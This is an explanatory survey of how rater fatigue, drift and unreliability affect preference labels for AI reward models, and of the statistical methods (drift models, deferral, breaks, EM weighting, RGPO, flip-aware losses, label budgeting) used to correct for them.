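Raters who were told to change their standards provide a good test of a drift model. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, ran one with essay scores. His model extends the Rasch formula to scores on a scale and gives rater $r$ a severity $\beta_{rt}$ on day $t$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = 1.7\,(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_{rk}), \qquad \beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r).$$

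The ability of the student who wrote essay $j$ is $\theta_j$, and $d_{rk}$ describes how reluctant the rater is to give score $k$ rather than $k-1$. The second part, the Markov link, makes each day's severity start from the previous day's. Its standard deviation $\sigma_r$ summarises how much the rater's severity drifts from day to day.

Ten ordinary raters scored 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter of the essays each day. Each rater scored them in a different random order. Uto told three more raters to change their severity in particular ways, and another two to favour certain scores.

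| Rater | Severity on days 1 to 4 | $\sigma_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Told to become stricter each day | −1.19, −1.06, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Told to become more lenient each day | 0.73, 0.32, 0.19, −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Told to alternate | −0.35, 0.16, −0.68, 0.17 | 0.72 |
| The ordinary rater who drifted most | −0.58, −0.94, −0.56, −0.36 | 0.37 |

The estimates move in the directions that Uto requested. An essay with a 50% chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores from the first rater on day one would have a 7% chance on day four. The alternating rater was supposed to be stricter on day four than on day two, but the estimates for those days barely differ. Nobody knows how much the raters' strictness really changed, so the test is better evidence for the direction of drift than for its size. One ordinary rater had a higher $\sigma_r$ than a rater who was drifting on purpose, so a collector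 can't use $\sigma_r$ to tell deliberate changes from ordinary ones.

In simulations, where the true severity was known, the Markov link reduced the typical error from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each. It therefore helps most when labels are scarce, as they usually are in AI training. But Uto generated the data from the model being tested, which favours it.

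In pairwise comparisons, drift mainly affects a rater's criteria rather than her severity. She might care more about brevity on Friday than on Monday. A collector could apply the same link to the weight she gives to length, so that each day's weight starts from the previous day's.

*Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) tries to estimate how many tasks suit each worker. It assumes that a worker's attention rises as she settles in and then falls. It estimates the true labels and each worker's changing quality together, using expectation-maximisation (EM) and the content of the tasks. On four datasets of images, quiz questions and documents, accounting for attention raised the accuracy of the combined labels by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

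However, Tu and colleagues replaced workers' answers with simulated ones that followed the assumed attention curve. The gain shows that the method can use such a pattern if it exists, but not that real workers follow it.

Their recommended number of tasks is also hard to trust. They say that a worker's attention declines once she has completed more than $\lambda$ tasks, but they model attention with a Poisson curve whose mean is $N/\lambda$, where $N is the number of tasks she is given. A Poisson curve peaks near its mean, so for a worker with 200 tasks and $\lambda = 50$, the modelled attention peaks at about the fourth task rather than the fiftieth. A collector shouldn't set session limits from $\lambda$ without checking the curve against her own gold results.

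### Passing work to a machine when the expert tires

In some projects, software labels the items it is sure about and passes the rest to a person. Standard methods for learning when to defer treat the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues let it vary over time. Their ideal rule passes item $x$ to the expert at time $t$ if

$$P_t(\text{expert correct} \mid x) \ge P(\text{software correct} \mid x).$$

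Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right about an item. It should consult an expert in the morning, when she is right 90% of the time, but decide the item itself once her accuracy has fallen to 75%.

One version of the method learns a separate deferral setting for each position in the sequence. The other uses a recurrent neural network to carry information forward from earlier items, including whether the expert was right when last consulted. Both were tested on photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real CIFAR-10H workers.

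| Worker whose accuracy the expert followed | Constant accuracy assumed | Separate setting for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The researchers also replayed the workers' 200 actual answers. The recurrent version beat the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

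The replay was an easy test because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same answers. The system therefore already had information about roughly when each person's accuracy would drop. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from the timing learned in training. A rater who loses concentration after 120 photographs on Monday may not do so at the same point on Tuesday. When Mou and colleagues simulated an unexpected 15-point drop in the first worker's accuracy, feedback improved performance by 0.58 points.

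They also found gains on chest X-rays and abusive tweets, but with simulated experts. For the X-rays, they took the pattern of a radiologist's week from a fatigue study and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. A hospital therefore can't use the size of that gain to predict its own.

If a system stops sending items to a tired expert, it gets no new data on whether she has recovered. It can occasionally send her an item to check.

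The rule needs changing when the purpose is to collect training data. A reward model learns little from a comparison it labels itself. Sending the comparison to a fresher rater is usually better, but this requires a separate estimate of each person's current accuracy. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) reports fewer labelling errors when she chose raters by mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy. Her raters were simulated, with accuracy that depended on those same factors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company could measure a real person's mood well enough to benefit.

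### When strain affects every rater in the same way

All of these models look for a rater who departs from the right answers, her colleagues or her own past. They can miss a change that affects everyone, such as the possible shift under prolonged strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call rater state bias. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of preferring a response by $\delta$, the average becomes

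$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. The number of raters does not appear in the formula, so collecting more labels leaves the shift $f\delta$ unchanged.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained preference raters would favour answers that comfort the user immediately and validate her feelings unconditionally. They provide an audit plan but no measurements of such raters. They suggest that a rater might carry distress over from a safety-labelling job or encounter upsetting conversations in the preference work itself.

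They make five predictions:

1. Raters who have seen more distressing content prefer unconditional validation more strongly.
2. Trained systems show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Systems trained by different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts.
4. Affected systems offer more validation relative to practical help.
5. On borderline safety prompts, affected systems are more likely to give support than to refuse.

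Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires data that companies hold. The others are about finished systems, which could have a comforting style because a company wanted one.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. For a pilot, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to collect five responses to each prompt from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. GPT-4o rather than people rated the new preference comparisons used to train that model, so the pilot can test whether the audit's measures of style are reliable, but not whether strain on human raters had any effect.

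A company could test the cause more directly by taking raters who have just finished a block of distressing safety work and giving a random half of them several paid days away from it before they compare responses. Both groups would then judge the same pairs, each with one comforting and one practical answer. If strain raised the share of comforting answers chosen from 50% to 65%, a test with about 170 independent labels from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If strained raters produced only a fifth of a project's labels, the project's overall share would rise by just 3 percentage points, and detecting that by comparing two whole projects would take about 4,400 independent labels from each. Raters who share a schedule or a vendor don't give independent labels, so real tests would need more.

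### What breaks have improved

A break could keep raters working longer, make their labels more accurate, or both. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) provides much better evidence for the first effect. Mechanical Turk workers had at least an hour of tasks available and could stop when they liked. One group occasionally saw a comic between tasks, another could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and a third had no breaks. The researchers tested each condition on three kinds of task, with 30 workers per combination of condition and task (270 in all), and kept pay equal across the groups.

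The published regression coefficients imply these changes in the amount of work done, compared with workers who had no breaks:

| Task | Comic | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as much | 3.0 times as much |
| Deciding whether to merge database entries | 2.8 times as much | 1.3 times as much (not significant) |
| Identifying the subject of an image | 1.5 times as much (not significant) | 0.5 times as much |

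Rzeszotarski and colleagues found slight improvements in accuracy and speed, but none were significant. Each group had so few workers that they could have missed a modest benefit. The comic was most useful in the reading task, and that result is more relevant to comparisons of long AI responses than the image results are. The comic may have relieved boredom rather than fatigue, since looking at it for a few seconds provides little rest.

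Keeping raters longer doesn't always improve a dataset. If a break with a comic strip persuades a bored rater to stay for another hour, the collector gets more labels, but some of the extra labels may be poor. The collector should therefore compare the number of labels with and without breaks, and also the accuracy of labels made at the same hour of work.

Longer breaks may improve performance more. Rzeszotarski and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of a break grew roughly with its length, though even pauses of 3 to 30 seconds could help. In 2015, the same group published further work on inserting short diversions into long runs of tasks. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) changed the order of sentence-editing tasks instead. People did simple tasks faster after others of the same type, and found complex ones less demanding after tasks on the same text. Starting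 with easier tasks helped them begin a complex one sooner, but didn't change the quality of their work on it or how long they took to finish it.

A collector could use this by grouping comparisons about the same conversation, so the rater doesn't have to reread it. She should still randomise the order of the groups so she can measure fatigue.

### Setting a session limit

If accuracy follows a curve like the logistic one above, the collector can choose a session length before work begins. Shorter sessions give her fresher raters, but she pays more often for them to log in, reread the instructions and settle into the work.

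When a comparison is hard to settle, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the rater's accuracy, so a label from a 75% accurate rater is worth about 39% of one from a 90% accurate rater. With the example curve and 20 paid minutes of preparation per session, the collector gets the most value for her money from sessions of about two hours. With five minutes of preparation, the best length is about an hour and a half. The curve's values are invented for illustration, so she would need to fit it to her own raters first.

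### When to rest a rater

A rater may lose concentration before the session limit, say after 40 minutes, so the collector also needs a rule based on results on gold items. Under the two-state model, a rater who misses two gold items in a row at the start of a session is slightly more likely to be disengaged than attentive. A simple approximation to the model is to have raters rest after two consecutive misses.

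The three-hour sessions from the fatigue test illustrate what such a rule costs. Each session has 60 three-minute comparisons, ten of which are gold questions. A paid 15-minute rest costs $7.75 at the average trainer's rate, the same as five ordinary labels. The table compares an attentive rater, who answers 90% of gold questions correctly, with one who guesses throughout.

| Rest the rater after | Attentive sessions with a needless rest | Cost of needless rests in 400 attentive sessions | Random labels bought from a guesser before the rest or the end of the session |
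|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 65% | $2,020 | 10 |
| Two misses in a row | 8% | $249 | 26 |
| Three misses in a row | 0.7% | $23 | 39 |

Resting every rater after a single miss is wasteful. Resting them after two misses is better than waiting for three if raters guess through more than about 3% of sessions and a rest always restores their attention. If a rest works only half the time, that threshold rises to roughly 7%.

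The rule gives less skilled raters more needless rests. A rater who gets 80% of gold questions right when fully attentive would be given a needless rest in 27% of sessions under the two-miss rule and 5% under the three-miss rule. Once the collector has enough gold results to know each rater's usual accuracy, she should use it to set the rule for that rater.

The collector can reasonably offer a paid 15-minute break after the chosen number of misses, then include a few extra gold questions when the rater returns. If she reaches the limit again, the collector can end the session and pay her for the rest of it. Without that pay, tired raters would have a reason to hide their fatigue, perhaps by consulting a chatbot. The collector should also check whether other raters missed the same gold questions, since the questions may be wrong.

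Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's changing accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide when to defer. Similar limits would make sense for alarms that prompt rest breaks. At an 8% false-alarm rate, an attentive rater would trigger about eight alarms in 100 sessions on average, so a few alarms don't justify dismissing her.

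## Combining the labels and training on them

Once a collector knows how reliable her raters are, she can drop some of their labels, give some more weight than others, or keep them all and adjust the training. The best choice depends on the type of error, because random errors weaken a reward model's scores while systematic ones can reverse them.

### What careless labels do to the scores

Suppose careful raters choose the better of two responses 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If raters judge 60% of comparisons carefully and guess on the rest ($\eta = 0.6$), they choose the better response $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 68\%$ of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels still scores the better response higher, but only by $\ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$, little more than half the correct difference.

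The trained system improves less when the score difference is smaller. With a penalty strength of 0.5, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the better response by 16 if the reward model has learned a score difference of 1.39, but only by 4.5 if the difference is 0.75. A developer can partly make up for this by weakening the penalty. The developer also needs about 2.8 times as many labels ($1/\eta^2$) to be equally sure which response is better.

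Now suppose, instead of guessing, raters pick the longer answer whenever they don't read. If the better answer is the shorter one, they choose it only $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of the time, and the learned difference is −0.08. If the better answer is the longer one, they choose it 88% of the time, and the difference is 1.99. The same amount of inattention now reverses one ranking and exaggerates the other, and more labels only make both wrong estimates more precise. Rater state bias would have a similar effect.

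Even random carelessness can reverse a ranking if raters check some qualities less carefully than others. Suppose accuracy is worth 1.39 points and brevity 1 point. Raters notice length at a glance, so the model learns the full point for brevity. But they check the facts in only 60% of comparisons, so it learns 0.75 for accuracy. A long, accurate answer should beat a short, inaccurate one by 0.39 points, but the model scores it 0.25 points lower.

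### Five ways to use uneven labels

| Choice | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unreliable raters | Errors come from particular people | Those people's good labels, and perhaps their point of view |
| Drop doubtful pairs | Errors cluster in particular comparisons | Hard cases and real disagreements |
| Weight the votes and keep the winner | Reliability scores are accurate and raters err independently | The losing votes |
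| Train on vote shares | Disagreement is informative | No labels, but the errors stay in |
| Change the loss | The developer can estimate how often labels are reversed | No labels, but each one counts for less |

Dropping raters works well if a few people cause most of the errors. If 40% of raters always guess and the rest never do, removing the guessers restores the difference to 1.39 and loses no information. But if everyone guesses 40% of the time, removing 40% of the raters leaves the difference at 0.75 and discards the useful information in their labels.

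The collector can drop pairs without knowing who labelled them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and trained the language model Llama3-8B on the results. The most successful method had six publicly available reward models score both responses in each pair, and flagged the pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher. The researchers then either removed the flagged pairs or reversed their labels. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers.

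| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels hurt on three. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged HelpSteer2 pairs, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that supplied no data. Reversing the label can't fix a poor prompt. Some of the flagged labels were already correct.

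No other method helped on all four datasets. Across all 13 methods, cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Yeh and Li found that removing 20–30% of the data worked best, but they varied that share for only two methods, and this range gave the best average score in only three of those eight combinations. The winning method may also have had an advantage, because reward models chose the pairs and another reward model scored the outcome. If these models favour the same kinds of response, the score would count that shared preference as quality.

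Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose removing pairs whose two responses score almost the same. They argue that labelling a response the winner misstates people's preferences much more when 55% would prefer it than when 95% would. To test whether score differences reflect agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, but less than half the time among the fifth with the smallest. They also report that reward models trained on the filtered data produced better systems.

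However, a reward model can learn the right score difference from single labels, because if 55% of people prefer one response, about 55% of the single labels on similar pairs will favour it. The filter also ignores the direction of the score difference, so it keeps a pair even when the model gives a much higher score to the response the rater rejected, which is where a mistake is most likely. And if raters favour long answers, the model will give long and short answers very different scores, so the filter will keep the biased pairs.

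### Training on the votes instead of the winner

When several raters vote on each pair of responses, a developer can train the reward model on the winner or on each response's share of the votes. The choice affects the size of the score differences the model learns. If each of five raters independently chooses the better response 80% of the time, the majority chooses it 94% of the time. A reward model trained on the winners learns a difference of 2.79, about twice the 1.39 that corresponds to an individual rater's 80%.

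Training on the share $v$ of votes for the first response avoids this. For a score difference $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-v\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-v)\ln\sigma(-\Delta).$$

If every pair has the same number of votes, a developer can get the same result by entering each vote as a separate label instead of combining the votes.

Dawid and Skene's model estimates the probability that a label is correct, which differs from the share of raters who chose it. If five raters, each 70% accurate, vote 3 to 2, the majority's share is 60%, but the probability that the majority is right is 70%. For a 5 to 0 vote, the figures are 100% and 98.6%. With 100 such raters split 60 to 40, the share is still 60%, but the probability is almost 100%. The developer needs the probability for factual questions but the share for matters of taste, where the probability would make a modest preference look nearly certain.

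### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues combine filtering, weighting and a modified loss in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They first use EM to estimate each rater's reliability score $q_j$ and the most probable label for each pair: first response better, second response better or tie. They drop the probable ties. For each remaining pair, they calculate the reliability-weighted share of votes for the first response, leaving out raters who voted for a tie, and convert it into a measure of agreement:

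$$P = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ chose first}} q_j}{\sum_j q_j}, \qquad s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

Agreement $s$ is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. The pair's weight is then

$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left(1 + \tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. (It is unrelated to the penalty strength in reinforcement learning.) Finally, they multiply the pair's DPO loss by $\tilde s$.

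For a 3 to 2 vote among equally reliable raters, $P = 0.6$ and $s = 0.03$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight is $\tfrac12(1+\tanh 0.058) = 0.53$. For a 5 to 0 vote at the same $\lambda$, $s = 1$ and the weight is $\tfrac12(1+\tanh 2) = 0.98$. The researchers use $\lambda = 1$ by default.

| Vote | Agreement $s$ | Weight, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Weight, $\lambda = 1$ | Weight, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
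| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The weight can never fall below one half, because $s$ is never negative. Huang and colleagues write that contested pairs get a minimal weight, but at the default setting a unanimous pair counts only 1.7 times as much as a 3 to 2 pair. The formula also reduces the weight of poor raters only modestly. Someone who chose among the three labels at random would have a reliability score of 0.33, and her vote would carry 42% of the weight of a vote from a rater with a score of 0.8, whereas the weighted vote described earlier would give her vote no weight.

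Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each MultiPref pair has labels from two crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. The baselines used majority votes with three training methods: DPO, SimPO (which needs no copy of the starting system) and IPO (which aims for a fixed gap between the responses). The researchers trained the language models Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and compared their answers with those of older GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompt sets. One of the AlpacaEval measures corrects for answer length.

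RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 were for SimPO, whose training went badly wrong on HelpSteer2. With SimPO on that dataset, RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% the model scored before any of this training. Gains were typically a few points or less.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref. The figures are win rates.

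| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no weights | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Full RGPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |
| EM labels without weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Weights without EM | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| EM labels, with $s$ itself as the weight | 39.06% | 35.54% | not reported |
| Full RGPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 39.05% | 36.07% | 44.40% |
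| Full RGPO, $\lambda = 3$ | 41.85% | 39.08% | 45.20% |

Weighting without EM did worse than a plain majority vote on two of the three measures. Using $s$ as the weight, which gives 3 to 2 votes almost no influence, did not improve results either. On AlpacaEval, the best results came from $\lambda = 3$, where the weights are nearly equal. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the EM labels. Small differences mean little, because the researchers report a single random seed and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard is only six of its 500 prompts.

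The EM step also filters the data. It classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under majority voting, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer pairs. This probably explains why training was 19% faster, which Huang and colleagues present as a separate advantage. RGPO also did better than dropping the labels that raters had marked as uncertain, but those were only 4% of labels. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO did using a simple rule, such as removing those with the closest votes.

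### A loss that allows for reversed labels

A developer with one label per pair can't measure agreement, but she can estimate which kinds of pairs raters tend to get wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first forms a true preference and that something, such as a distraction, then reverses her label with probability $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is the probability that a careful rater would give the recorded label, the probability of seeing that label is

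$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p),$$

and the training loss is $-\ln\tilde p$. This is the attentiveness formula with $\eta = 1-2\varepsilon$, except that $\varepsilon$ varies by pair instead of by rater. A logistic model predicts it from the responses' length, how predictable their text is to the language model, and how far apart their current scores are. The researchers train this model and the language model in turn.

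Plain DPO gives the most weight to labels that disagree most with the model being trained. If the model gives the recorded label only a 10% chance of being right, that label changes the score difference in proportion to 0.9. The flipping-aware loss reduces this to 0.21 when the assumed probability of a flipped label is $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it moves the score difference in the opposite direction.

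Earlier methods used the same $\varepsilon$ for every pair. In the example where raters choose the better response 68% of the time, the true $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. cDPO trains the model toward only 80% confidence in each label, which shrinks the learned difference further, from 0.75 to 0.44. rDPO corrects the loss so that it recovers 1.39 on average, as the flipping-aware loss does if its estimate of $\varepsilon$ is right. Knowing who guesses is still better. If the guessers are 40% of the raters, dropping them leaves 2.3 times as much information about the score difference as keeping everyone and correcting the loss.

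Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and trained several language models on the data. The table shows results for a small model, Pythia-1B, on HH Golden. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs the model ranked correctly, and the win rate compares its answers with those it gave before preference training.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, flipping-aware | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, flipping-aware |
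|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 99.2% | 34.1% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 98.1% | 30.0% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

The method also did best on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels reversed, its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

These reversals were systematic. The researchers reversed every pair to which a logistic model gave a high enough flip probability, and a second model using only length predicted those probabilities with a correlation of 0.935. DPO's accuracy on HH Golden fell by roughly one point for each point of reversed labels, as expected if it had learned the reversed preference for that kind of pair. The experiment therefore shows the damage a systematic error can do, and that the method can repair it when the errors follow the pattern it assumes.

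When no extra labels were reversed, the flipping-aware loss hardly changed the quality of the answers. Its win rate was 0.35 points higher than the best alternative's on HH Golden and 0.15 points lower on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI system. The method also cannot correct a preference for long answers, because it uses the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which one is longer. It can only learn that labels on certain kinds of pairs are unreliable.

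### Whether weighting silences minorities

All methods that judge raters by agreement reward conformity. This does little harm when the task has a right answer and most raters know it. On matters of taste, a sincere rater with an unusual preference loses influence on every pair she labels, including those where her view is common. Coyne lists removing raters for "too many unexpected responses" among the choices developers face, and finds that developers often give partial reasons for such choices or none.

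The loss of influence builds on itself. Suppose the three raters in a 3 to 2 majority usually agree with the crowd and have reliability scores of 0.9, while the two dissenters usually disagree with it and have scores of 0.2. RGPO then treats the vote as 87 to 13. At $\lambda = 1$, the weight of that pair of answers rises from 0.51 to 0.71, more than the 0.64 for a 4 to 1 vote among equally reliable raters. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, raters split 2 to 2 on a question about keeping food warm, and RGPO labelled one answer the winner. The researchers say they don't mean to force a single correct answer on such questions, but the system is trained only on which answer won and which lost.

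One remedy is to weight raters by self-consistency, so that a dissenter who gives the same answers a week later keeps her influence. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such checks and would discount answers that don't reflect an opinion. But a rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent and would get a high weight. Inconsistent raters may lean one way, as the PluriHarms raters seemed to, in which case discounting them shifts the result. The weights are also imprecise unless raters answer many items more than once.

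Another remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each group of raters, or one model with adjustments for each group. A minority's preferences then count within its own model. But the developer has to choose the groups, and traits such as education and politics explained little of the variation in PluriHarms. Small groups also supply few labels. If a group makes up 5% of the raters and the project has 1,000 labels on some issue, any percentage estimated from the group's labels has a margin of error of about 13 points. The developer must also decide which group's model to use when she doesn't know who is asking.

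Keeping the distribution of votes avoids choosing groups, but reinforcement learning can distort that distribution. If 70% of people prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, a reward model trained on vote shares learns a reward difference of 0.85. If the system starts out giving each answer half the time, training with a penalty strength of 1 leads it to give the blunt answer 70% of the time, matching the population. At a strength of 0.5 it gives the blunt answer 84% of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 99.98% of the time. Even a perfect match would give some people the answer they dislike, so the system would do better to find out which style the user wants.

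### Spending a fixed number of labels

All of these methods work better with more votes per pair, but extra votes leave fewer labels for new pairs. Suppose a developer can buy 10,000 labels and wants to know how much people value brevity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate a price of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, so the labels would cost $1,000 to $7,000. Collecting them at their team's pace would take about a month. Suppose also that raters choose the shorter answer 70% of the time on average, and that this rate varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

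| Plan | Pairs covered | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 10,000 | 0.9 points |
| Five labels per pair | 2,000 | 1.2 points |
| Five labels on 960 pairs, one on each of the others | 6,160 | 1.0 points |

The second plan would need about 17,600 labels to match the first plan's precision. The mixed plan loses only 0.1 points and keeps the earlier plan's 960 shared comparisons for estimating the skill of 20 raters.

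New pairs also cost something to prepare. If preparing a pair costs as much as $c$ labels, the best number of labels per pair is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c\,V_{\text{raters}}}{V_{\text{pairs}}}},$$

where $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance among raters judging the same pair and $V_{\text{pairs}}$ is the variance between pairs. In this example, the values are 0.17 and 0.04. If a language model writes the responses cheaply and $c = 0.25$, one label per pair is best. If an expert has to write the prompt and $c = 4$, the best number is four.

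Research on other tasks also favours spreading labels over more items. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proves that labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly if workers' quality exceeds a threshold. The experiments used images. Spreading also worked better for the emotion labels in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*. But more pairs don't help if the labels are bad. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their initial data, whereas adding checked pairs steadily improved their reward model.

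A developer who needs to know how opinion divides on particular questions should concentrate labels on fewer questions. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring an even split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels per question, so the same 10,000 labels would cover about 100 questions.

### Checks before release

Before using the reward model, the developer should test it on pairs held out from both training and the choice of weights, where several experts have settled which answer is better. If two versions of the model disagree on 10% of pairs, she needs roughly 870 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in accuracy. She should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is shorter, because a shared preference for length among raters lowers accuracy mainly on these pairs, while random carelessness lowers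 it on all kinds.

For matters of taste, developers should compare the model with held-out labels from each group of raters, since an average can hide a large drop in agreement with one group. Suppose weighting the labels raises agreement with 90% of raters from 70% to 75% and lowers agreement with the other 10% from 68% to 50%. Overall agreement rises from 69.8% to 72.5%, although the model now predicts the smaller group's choices no better than chance.

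She should also train the model without the weights, using the same pairs and several random seeds. If the weighted method drops some pairs, she should do another run that drops the same number at random. She can also do a run with the weights shuffled among the pairs, which keeps their overall size but removes any link to reliability. If the real weights do no better than the shuffled ones on the experts' pairs, she should leave the weights out.
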